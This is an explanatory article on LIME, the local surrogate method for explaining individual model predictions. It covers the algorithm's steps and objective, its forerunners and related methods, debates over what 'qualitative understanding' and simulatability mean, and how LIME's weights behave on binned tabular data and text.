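# LIME and qualitative understanding: what local explanations show about inputs and predictions, and where they fall short

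## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The user sees a short list of words, image patches or table entries, each with a positive or negative weight. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME as a way to help people decide whether to trust a prediction before acting on it, or a model before using it.

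The models LIME explains are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes and usually return a probability for each class. A classifier is a black box when its user can only give it inputs and read its outputs. Some companies keep the internals of their models secret, but even with full access, people learn very little from inspecting a random forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters. LIME treats every model as a black box, including those whose internals users can inspect.

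In the opening example of Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what she knows of medicine. Explanations can also expose faults that validation accuracy doesn't reveal. In one medical data set, the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class the model had to predict, in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the ID would do well in validation but fail on new patients. This fault is easy to find when "patient ID" is at the top of an explanation, but very hard to find by looking at the raw data and predictions.

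### Forerunners

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. The tree is a surrogate, an interpretable model designed to copy the behaviour of another model (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes had a fidelity of 86 to 96 percent. TREPAN's tree is a global surrogate because it has to represent the whole network. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a companion to the LIME paper, argues that global surrogates are often either unreadable or too simple to represent the original model.

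In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explain a single prediction with the gradient of the predicted probability at the input. For each feature, a positive sign means that a slight increase raises the probability, and the absolute value gives the strength of the effect. They tried a version of this on the iris flower data set, asking why a flower was not an *Iris versicolor*. The explanation was that *Iris setosa* has smaller petals and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, a difference that a single ranking of features for the whole data set would have obscured. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that gradients have a weakness where the model is confident, because the probability hardly changes there and the gradient is close to zero.

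In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) perturbed the input and showed that changing one feature at a time can make relevant features seem irrelevant. For example, the expression "1 OR 1" stays true when either 1 is hidden, so neither 1 seems to matter. They therefore averaged a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, and proved that the result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. In the example, the expression has a three-quarters chance of being true when both values are hidden, and the two 1s share the remaining quarter equally.

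### Four demands on an explainer

LIME takes the surrogate from Craven and Shavlik's line of work, but fits it around one input only, and it changes several features at once. Ribeiro and colleagues arrived at this design from four characteristics that they want from any method of explanation:

- It should be interpretable, that is, "provide qualitative understanding between the input variables and the response", and do so within the limits of its reader. A linear model in which hundreds of features matter fails this test even if the reader can look up every coefficient.
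- It should be locally faithful: the explanation must match how the model behaves in the vicinity of the input. A feature can matter a great deal across the whole data set and not at all for this input, or the reverse.
- It should be model-agnostic, able to explain any model, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.
- It should give a global perspective, so that a user can judge the model as a whole as well as one of its outputs.

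Making an explanation more interpretable tends to make it less faithful to the model, since the only completely faithful description of a model is the model itself. LIME balances interpretability and fidelity near a single input.

### The algorithm on a four-word sentence

In the companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explain how two classifiers judge the sentiment of a short sentence, "This is not bad." One is a logistic regression on single words. The other is an LSTM, a neural network suited to sequences, which works on sentence embeddings. These are long rows of numbers that people can't interpret.

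LIME first describes the input using interpretable features, which are yes/no features that a person can understand, whatever features the model itself uses. For text, each feature records whether a particular word, such as "This" or "is", is present. The original sentence contains all four of its words, so it becomes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). In the notation of the 2016 paper, *x* is the input as the model receives it and *x′* is this vector of ones.

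LIME next makes altered copies of the text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the software does this. For each copy, it picks a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then randomly chooses that many words and deletes every occurrence of them. The copy "This is bad", for instance, is recorded as (1, 1, 0, 1), where the 0 marks the deleted word. The software makes 5,000 copies by default. Four distinct words allow only 15 different deletions, so each appears many times. Thirty distinct words allow about a billion, so 5,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of them.

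LIME runs the black box on every copy *z* and records *f(z)*, the predicted probability of the class being explained. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the black box gives the class "positive" a probability of 0.9 when a text contains both "not" and "bad", and 0.2 otherwise.

The copies do not all count equally. How much a copy counts depends on its closeness to the original, by an exponential kernel:

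$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *D(x, z)* is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast a copy's influence falls with distance. The distance depends only on the inputs, not on the black box's answers. The text software uses the cosine distance between the yes/no vectors, which depends only on the share of words deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau write the denominator as 2ν² instead of σ², and the default is ν = 0.25 (the code sets it to 25 because it multiplies the distance by 100). With that default, a copy of the four-word sentence has an influence of 0.87 with one word missing, 0.50 with two and 0.14 with three, and the empty text has almost none. The copies and their influence form the neighbourhood in which LIME approximates the black box.

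LIME then picks at most *K* features to show. The 2016 version picks them with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A heavy penalty forces every coefficient to zero. As the penalty is reduced, features enter the model one after another, and LIME keeps the first *K*. With *K* = 2, LIME picks "not" and "bad" for the invented black box.

Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so LIME uses it only for the choice and then fits the chosen features afresh by least squares. The fit minimises the locally weighted squared loss:

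$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

For each copy, *z* is the text that the black box receives and *z′* is its yes/no vector. The black box's output is *f(z)*, and the surrogate's is *g(z′)*. The surrogate adds up the weights of the words present, and the software adds a constant. The loss squares the difference between the two outputs, multiplies it by how much the copy counts, and sums the results over all copies. For the invented black box, the best fit gives "not" and "bad" a weight of 0.47 each, with a constant of −0.15. The surrogate then returns 0.80 for the full sentence, compared with the black box's 0.9, and 0.33 when one of the two words is missing, compared with 0.2.

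The user sees a bar chart with two positive bars of equal length. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same signs for their real LSTM. Both "not" and "bad" had positive weights because only the combination produces the positive prediction, and the surrogate has no term for combinations.

### The general objective

The steps above approximate a single formula. LIME's explanation of the input *x*, written ξ(*x*), is

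$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\,\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

The black box is *f*. *G* is the family of surrogates, such as linear models or decision trees, and *g* is one member of it. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood that π*ₓ* defines. Ω(*g*) measures the complexity of *g*, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. "Argmin" means that LIME returns the surrogate with the smallest sum of 𝓛 and Ω(*g*). Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any linear model with more than *K* non-zero weights, which turns the complexity term into a hard limit. Searching through every set of *K* features would take too long, so LIME uses Lasso to choose them.

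The current LIME software differs slightly from this algorithm. According to its documentation, Lasso is optional. By default, the program adds features one by one if the user wants six or fewer. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits the final model with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty has little effect for text when LIME uses 5,000 copies of a document with a few dozen distinct words. The change in feature selection can matter more because it affects which words the user sees.

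Other kinds of input need other interpretable features. For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and switches a patch off by painting it grey. For tables, it divides numerical columns into ranges and treats each range as a yes/no feature. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the prediction, because the tint is in all of them. When there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately. For one photograph, Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues obtained a different set of patches for each label, and the fretboard explained the "electric guitar" prediction.

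Querying the model takes up almost all of LIME's running time. On a 2016 laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbed copies of the input, and around ten minutes for the Inception network.

### From one explanation to several

Each explanation covers only one input, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a second algorithm, SP-LIME, which gives the user a more global view by selecting a handful of explanations to read. It builds a table with a row for each explained input and a column for each interpretable feature, filled with the absolute values of the weights. A feature's overall importance is the square root of its column's sum, so features that help to explain many inputs rank high. SP-LIME then repeatedly adds the explanation whose features contribute the most importance not already covered, until it reaches the number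 of explanations the user is willing to read. This greedy procedure guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 percent, of the best possible total importance. The 2016 paper leaves the selection step open for images, since patches from different pictures don't share columns in the table.

### Related methods and present use

Like other feature attribution methods, LIME gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. Researchers often compare it with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), builds on Shapley values, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method does. It scores a feature by its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which features could be added. Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients. It adds them up along a straight line from a neutral baseline,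 such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's total by the difference between that feature's actual and baseline values.

LIME remains one of the most common methods in the field. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the 2016 LIME article by 21 January 2025. Citations measure attention more than use, but the survey also describes applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. It catalogues 48 variants, including versions for sound recordings, heart signals and graphs. Knab and colleagues group the variants by the problem each is meant to fix: poor locality, poor fidelity, explanations that users cannot easily read, instability, or slowness. They found no public code for about half of the methods, and many of the papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

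## What the criterion asks for

The first requirement for an explainer is that its explanations "provide qualitative understanding between the input variables and the response". The 2016 paper doesn't define "qualitative", and the words "of the relationship" seem to be missing after "understanding". They appear in another sentence of the paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues write that to explain a prediction is to present text or images that give qualitative understanding "of the relationship between the instance's components", such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and the model's prediction.

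The reader should understand how the parts of one input relate to the model's output for it. According to the paper, whether an explanation meets this criterion depends on the reader. Machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

In their companion paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues describe explaining a prediction as giving users a rationale for it "and/or" counterfactual knowledge, meaning what would happen if the components were different. A rationale can leave out counterfactual knowledge. In one of their examples of a rationale, a website tells a customer that it recommended a book because of her interest in Russian literature. She learns why she got the recommendation, but can't tell whether an interest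 in Russian history would have produced it too.

### The flu example

In the flu example, sneezing and headache count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. The list shows the doctor which symptoms mattered to the prediction, in which direction each one pushed it, and which mattered most. She might also want to know how far these effects extend, for instance whether a headache would count towards flu in a child or in a patient with a high fever, but the list doesn't show that.

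The entry "no fatigue" needs careful reading because it describes an absence. If the absence of fatigue counts against flu, the doctor will probably infer that the model would have given a higher probability of flu to the same patient with fatigue. This is a counterfactual claim, not just a rationale for the prediction, and it is only as good as the surrogate's estimate for a patient the model wasn't given.

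Since the understanding is only qualitative, she need not be able to work out that the probability would fall from, say, 0.8 to 0.6 without the headache. She also learns nothing about how the model computes its answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions of interpretability. LIME offers only post-hoc explanation, which comes after the prediction and leaves the model as it is. The list shows only what mattered for this patient's prediction, not what affects the model's predictions in general.

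### The model's output and the real outcome

In statistics, "response" often means the real outcome that a model tries to predict, such as whether the patient has the flu. LIME explains only the model's output, and its formulas don't include the true diagnosis. A positive weight for headache means that headache raises this model's probability of flu. The doctor has to use her own medical knowledge to judge whether headache is a good sign of flu.

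Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was informative about a classifier but would be absurd as a description of the subject matter. They trained the classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

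A weight also doesn't identify a cause. In an example philosophers of explanation often discuss, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't seem to explain the height. A model could still predict the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, and LIME would correctly give the shadow a large weight. When the sun sinks, the shadow lengthens and the model's prediction rises, but the pole stays the same. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list causality as a separate property, which a model has when the change it predicts would also occur in the real system. They add that an explanation can help reveal that a model lacks this property.

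### An earlier use in statistics

Writers on data mining had asked for qualitative understanding before LIME. They wanted to know how the joint values of the inputs relate to the predicted response. "Joint" includes combinations of inputs, such as "not" with "bad". The LIME paper's sentence on qualitative understanding doesn't mention combinations.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, describes tools for this purpose. To interpret a fitted model, he writes, is to learn which inputs most influence its output and what form the dependence takes. For the form, he introduced the partial dependence plot. The analyst sets one input to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve:

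$$\bar{F}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}(z, x_{i,\text{rest}})$$

Here *z* is the value of the chosen input, *F̂* is the fitted model, *N* is the number of rows, and *x* with the subscript "rest" stands for the other inputs in row *i*.

Friedman fitted a model of income to questionnaires from 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The curve for age rose to a peak at 45–54 and then fell, so saying that age raises or lowers income would have been wrong for part of the range. He also plotted pairs of inputs for a second data set, on garnets. The model's estimate of titanium hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, but depended on it increasingly as zirconium rose. The shape of a curve and the interaction between two inputs are qualitative facts that one signed number per feature can't express.

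The precedent resembles LIME's criterion more in substance than in wording. When introducing these tools, Friedman uses "qualitatively" to describe how well the fitted model reflects the true relationship in the world, not what a reader grasps. He writes that the tools can provide information about that relationship only to the extent that the model reflects it. His plots also average over the whole data set, whereas LIME's criterion concerns a single prediction.

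### Foreseeing consequences without calculation

"Qualitative" has a more exact meaning in the philosophy of science. By the criterion de Regt and Dieks set out in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules, and that heat makes them move faster, can see without calculating the amount that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside.

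A reader can use a short LIME explanation in the same way. If headache has a positive bar, she can see without adding up any weights that the surrogate's probability of flu would be lower without the headache. With hundreds of bars, she could still do this easily for one symptom, but she could hardly predict the effect of changing several at once.

For de Regt and Dieks, intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* names scientists' skills as the main factor. That fits the LIME paper's insistence on taking the user's limitations into account. The review also notes that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible.

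De Regt distinguishes the intelligibility of a theory from the understanding of a phenomenon. Understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. In LIME's case, the surrogate corresponds to the theory and the black box's behaviour to the phenomenon. Someone can therefore understand the surrogate perfectly and still misunderstand the black box, which is why the LIME paper also requires local fidelity. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that de Regt's conditions may be too weak, because a story invented to fit the facts seems able to meet them. The same objection bears on whether a partly false surrogate can give understanding.

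De Regt and Dieks define intelligibility by what people can do, and Ylikoski takes a similar view of understanding in general. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), he follows Wittgenstein in arguing that understanding is an ability rather than a sensation or an experience. On this view, a doctor who feels that the bar chart has made everything clear may be mistaken, and we can find out by giving her a task that requires using it.

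### Simulatability

Machine-learning researchers have designed tasks of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most work on interpretability relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim put the LIME paper in this group. Others declared that a class of models, such as linear models with few features, was interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. LIME's algorithm does this too.

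They proposed two tasks that measure how well a person can simulate the model. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must work out how to change the input to get a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They changed the counterfactual task so that the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale. In the flu example, a forward test would use a new patient, while a counterfactual test would use the same patient, now with fatigue. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual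 version to explanations of language models.

A participant can score well on such tests without learning anything from the explanation. LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test input can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, a doctor can also predict its output by diagnosing the patient herself. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs and balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions. They also compared each method with a baseline in which participants saw the same examples without explanations. Under these conditions, LIME helped participants predict the model's output for tabular data but had no clear effect for text.

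*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that simulation tasks can assess both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can understand it. But a low score doesn't show which one failed, because a participant who correctly reads an unfaithful explanation will also predict the wrong output.

An explanation may also imply nothing about some changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of explanations that language models write for their own answers, excludes these inputs from its precision measure. Annotators judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entails an answer to a changed question. If it doesn't, the changed question counts as unsimulatable. Precision is the share of simulatable questions on which the annotators' inference matches the model's actual answer.

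Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, drew a similar distinction within months of the original paper. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they argue that the core question of interpretable machine learning is whether people can accurately predict what a model will do. They split this into coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how accurate those predictions are) and effort. Their example is a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A LIME explanation partly explains why the model put one person below that figure, but they concede that a reader can't tell which other people the explanation applies to. In their simulations, they had to assume that it applied to everyone within a chosen distance of the original person. They proposed if-then rules as an alternative. For example, if someone has no education beyond high school,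 the model almost always predicts a low income. A reader can tell exactly whom this rule covers.

### A count in place of understanding

LIME's objective includes none of these abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues describe its interpretability term, Ω(*g*), as "a measure of complexity (as opposed to interpretability)". For a linear surrogate, Ω limits the number of non-zero weights to *K*, and LIME chooses within that limit by fit alone. Ω therefore does not distinguish a two-word explanation in everyday words from one in technical terms that the reader has never seen.

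The formula has symbols for the black box, the surrogate, the input and the neighbourhood, but none for the reader. The reader's abilities are taken into account beforehand, when someone chooses which interpretable features to use and how large to make *K*. The 2016 paper suggests that *K* could be as large as the user can handle, but keeps it constant and leaves other values to future work. *K* was ten patches for the guitar photograph. People differ enormously in how much they can handle. In their companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and contrast it with a user who patiently analysed 29,050.

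A fixed limit has a practical advantage over a gradual penalty. If Ω were a gradual penalty, LIME would have to add a number of words to a squared error, and someone would have to decide how to weigh each extra word against the error. But a shorter explanation isn't always better. For the invented classifier that needs both "not" and "bad" to call a sentence positive, setting *K* to 1 would leave only one of the two words on the chart, and the reader wouldn't learn that the other matters just as much.

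Doshi-Velez and Kim would call the count a proxy. They accept proxies once experiments with people have validated them, but ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). Lipton questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* suggests that stability may be the only criterion researchers can effectively evaluate without human participants. If so, *K* can keep an explanation short, but researchers would have to test with people whether readers understand it.

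### Four tests

The criterion becomes testable when it is split into four parts:

- Direction: the sign of a weight should match the way the feature pushes the black box's output near the input. If headache has a positive weight, the model should give a lower probability of flu to similar patients without a headache.
- Relevance: the features on the list should be the ones that matter most to this prediction, in the right order, and the features left out should matter little.
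- Scope: there should be a definite set of inputs for which the direction and relevance hold, and the reader should be able to tell whether a new input belongs to it.
- What the reader can do: someone who has seen the explanation should predict the black box's output on new or changed inputs better than someone who has seen only the input and the prediction. Researchers can measure this only with human participants.

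## What a LIME weight says

A reader can apply the direction test to a weight only if she knows what comparison the weight is based on. A positive bar for an age range could mean that the output rises with age, or that the output would be lower outside that range, and one can be true of a prediction without the other. The meaning depends on how LIME makes the altered copies, which differs for tables, texts and images.

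### Tables: one range of values against the others

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software handles a table of numbers by default. It splits each column of the training data into four quartile bins, each holding a quarter of the rows, and records the mean and standard deviation within each bin. To make an altered copy, it picks one of the four bins for each feature, with equal chances, and draws a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. As with text, it makes 5,000 copies by default. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that quartile bins are still the default.

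For each copy, LIME records a 1 for every feature whose value lies in the same bin as the input's, and a 0 for every other feature. The surrogate uses only these ones and zeros, so the user sees a bar for a range such as "37 < age ≤ 48" rather than for age itself. For a categorical feature, such as occupation, a 1 means the copy has the same category as the input. An entry like "no fatigue" in the flu example can arise this way. The patient has no fatigue, and LIME compares copies that share this value with copies that don't.

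The software picks each feature's bin independently, so features that are correlated in the training data aren't correlated in the copies. A copy can pair an age of 19 with the marital status "widowed". Many models receive a categorical column such as occupation as a set of yes/no columns, one per job. Patel warns that if the user doesn't specify that these columns belong together, LIME produces copies with two occupations or none.

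The neighbourhood is also much wider than "local" suggests. LIME measures a copy's distance from the input by counting the features that fall outside the input's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75*d*) for *d* features. At that width, a copy that shares no bin with the input still counts about half as much as one that shares them all. With ten features, only about one random copy in a million shares all ten bins, so a set of 5,000 will usually contain none.

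With enough copies, the weights settle around fixed values, for which Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula. When the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, it becomes

$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid b_j = b_j^{*}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here *p* is the number of bins per feature, and 𝔼 is the average over the copies. The copy's bin for feature *j* is *b_j*, and the input's is *b_j\**. The first average covers only copies in the input's bin, and the second covers all copies. The factor *p*/(*p* − 1) corrects for this overlap, so the weight equals the mean output in the input's bin minus the mean output in the other bins.

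A positive bar for "37 < age ≤ 48" means that the black box's output is higher, on average, for copies in that range than for copies outside it. The bar isn't a slope, and its sign can be the opposite of the slope's. In one example, a random forest predicts Boston house prices using features that include the percentage of "lower status" residents in the area. For a house in an area where this percentage is low, the bar is positive. A reader who took it for a slope would wrongly conclude that a higher percentage raises the predicted price.

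### A linear model with one input

The difference is easiest to see with a black box that returns its only input, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose the training data are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Raising *x* by one always raises the output by one. LIME's four bins are each five units wide, and the weight depends on the bin that contains the input:

| Input's bin | Mean output in this bin | Mean output in the other three | Weight |
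|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −10 |
| −5 to 0 | −2.5 | 0.83 | −3.33 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | +3.33 |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | +10 |

The slope is +1 in every row, but two of the weights are negative. For an input of −3, the chart shows a negative bar for the range from −5 to 0. This means that the output is higher in the other ranges on average, although it is lower still in the lowest range. It does not mean that raising *x* lowers the output. The sign passes the direction test for a move to another range, averaged over all the other ranges, but fails it for a small step up or down.

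Inputs of 1 and 4 both get a LIME weight of 3.33, but the weight jumps to 10 as *x* passes 5, so explanations are unstable near the edge of a bin. For a linear model, SHAP's score is the coefficient times the input's value minus the feature's average, so the scores would be 1 and 4 for these inputs. LIME makes the same comparison more coarsely. Both methods show whether this value of *x* puts the output above or below what other values would give.

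LIME can also give no weight to a feature that the black box uses. With five bins instead of four, the middle bin runs from −2 to 2, and the mean output is 0 in all five bins. For an input of 1, *x* then gets a weight of 0, although it is the only feature the black box uses. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a linear model with ten features. LIME gave the features clear weights with four bins, but all ten weights for the same input fell to nearly zero with five. Garreau and von Luxburg don't consider this a good property, since a technical setting shouldn't erase a meaningful feature from an explanation.

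The default four bins prevent this when the data are symmetrical, but not when they are skewed. Suppose *x* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, as waiting times often do. For *f*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives weights of about −1.25, −0.79, −0.09 and +2.13, from the lowest quarter of the data to the highest. An input in the third quarter is above the median, yet it gets a small negative weight that a user would probably overlook.

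### Several features

For a linear model with any number of features, the weight of feature *j* is

$$\text{weight}_j = \lambda_j\,\Bigl(\tilde\mu_{j,\text{in}} - \tilde\mu_{j,\text{out}}\Bigr)$$

where λ*ⱼ* is the model's own coefficient, the first mean is the feature's average value among copies in the input's bin, and the second is its average among copies in the other bins. Doubling the coefficient doubles the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg regard this proportionality as reassuring, because a method that misrepresented a linear model could hardly be trusted with a neural network. For linear models, this formula holds for any kernel width.

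But the factor in brackets differs between features, so the lengths of two bars don't show which coefficient is larger. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They explained the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ on data with ten features and got weights of about 11.4 for *x*₁, −4.1 for *x*₂ and zero for the other eight. Although the two coefficients are equal in size, one bar is almost three times as long as the other. In the simplified version, one kernel width reduced the weight of *x*₂ to zero. In the default version, the kernel width can't do this to a linear model, though it can change the signs of weights for other models.

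LIME correctly gives the eight unused features weights of zero, and this result isn't limited to linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if a black box's outputs are bounded, any feature it ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. They checked this with a model of wine quality that ignored six of its features, and all six weights were zero up to noise. The proof depends on LIME sampling each feature independently, which is also why it produces unlikely samples such as 19-year-old widows. An ignored feature's bin is then independent of the features the black box uses, so the mean output is the same in all of its bins. If LIME kept the correlations in the training data, an ignored feature could pick up weight from a related feature that matters. A weight clearly different from zero is therefore good evidence that the black box uses the feature, but a weight of zero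 doesn't reliably show that the feature is ignored.

LIME can give a nonzero weight to a feature that affects a black box's output elsewhere but not near the input. Suppose a model has two features and returns 1 if both are in their top bins, and 0 otherwise. If an input has its first feature in the top bin and its second in the bottom bin, changing only the first leaves the output at 0. But of LIME's perturbed copies with the first feature in its top bin, a quarter also have the second in its top bin, so the model returns 1 for them. It returns 0 for every copy with the first feature outside its top bin. With a wide kernel, LIME therefore gives the first feature a weight of +0.25.

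This weight fails the direction test, whether the change is a small step or a move to another range. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of artefact with a regression tree fitted to a single bump on a flat surface. LIME gave the first feature a large weight for inputs far from the bump if they were in line with it. Such alignments become less common as the number of features grows. A distance that uses the features' actual values, and not only their bins, might also reduce the effect.

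*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) criticises LIME for taking its bins from the whole data set and reusing them for every input. The bin edges may therefore be far from the values at which the black box's prediction changes. The paper compares this to dividing one photograph into patches and using the same outlines for unrelated photographs.

### Tables without bins

Users can switch the bins off so that the surrogate uses the features' actual values. According to Patel, a weight is then a local slope, the change in the surrogate's output when the feature rises by one standard deviation of the training data.

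Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a version without bins that they call C-LIME. It draws copies from a bell curve centred on the input, counts them all equally and fits an ordinary linear model. They proved that, as the number of copies grows, C-LIME gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, a method that averages the black box's gradient over a cloud of points around the input. If the copies vary by the same amount σ in every feature, the result is

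$$\text{weight}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(a)}{\partial a_j}\right] = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(a_j, f(a)\bigr)}{\sigma^2}$$

where *a* is a randomly drawn copy. The expression in the middle is the average slope over the cloud. The covariance on the right is positive if the output tends to be high where feature *j* is high, and C-LIME can estimate it without access to the gradient. Averaging is useful because the gradient of a complex model can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, which makes its value at a single point less meaningful.

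For *f*(*x*) = *x*, this weight is 1 for every input. For linear models with several features, the weights are proportional to the true coefficients, which the binned version doesn't guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues also compared C-LIME and SmoothGrad on small neural networks, including one that predicts the bankruptcy of Polish companies and one that predicts whether visitors to an online shop will buy something. About 100 copies were enough for the two methods to give nearly the same explanations.

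A slope is easier to check against the direction test, but it isn't always more informative. In Friedman's model of shoppers' incomes, the curve for age peaked at 45–54. Near the peak the slope is close to zero, so LIME without bins would give age little weight for a 50-year-old. With bins, the weight would be positive, because the model predicts higher incomes at that age than at most others. For a 25-year-old, the binned weight would probably be negative because being young lowers the prediction, while the slope would be positive because the prediction rises with age. Both are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which version produced the chart could easily mistake one for the other.

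Bins may also help the surrogate fit the black box. Patel used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. The median surrogate reproduced 62 percent of the variation in the forest's output across the copies with the default bins, and about 55 percent without bins.

### Texts: a word against its absence

For a text, the interpretable feature has only one alternative, since a word is either present or deleted. The sign of its weight should show whether the output would fall or rise without the word. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the weights for this case as well. With a wide kernel and a text of *d* distinct words, the weight of word *j* is approximately proportional to

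$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid w_j \in x\bigr]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid w_k \in x\bigr]$$

The first term is the mean output over copies that contain the word. The second is, roughly, the mean output over copies that contain some other word. A copy that still contains a given word has usually lost fewer of the other words too, so without this comparison, every word's weight would also reflect the fuller texts in which the word tends to appear.

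LIME's weights for simple models are mostly as expected. If a model returns 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a model that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a weight of about 0.7, "about" and "everything" about 0.2 each, and every other word almost nothing. The signs are right, and "food", the only word sufficient by itself, gets the largest weight. But in a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. Their weights are positive because each word affects the output in some copies of the review where LIME has also deleted one or more of the others.

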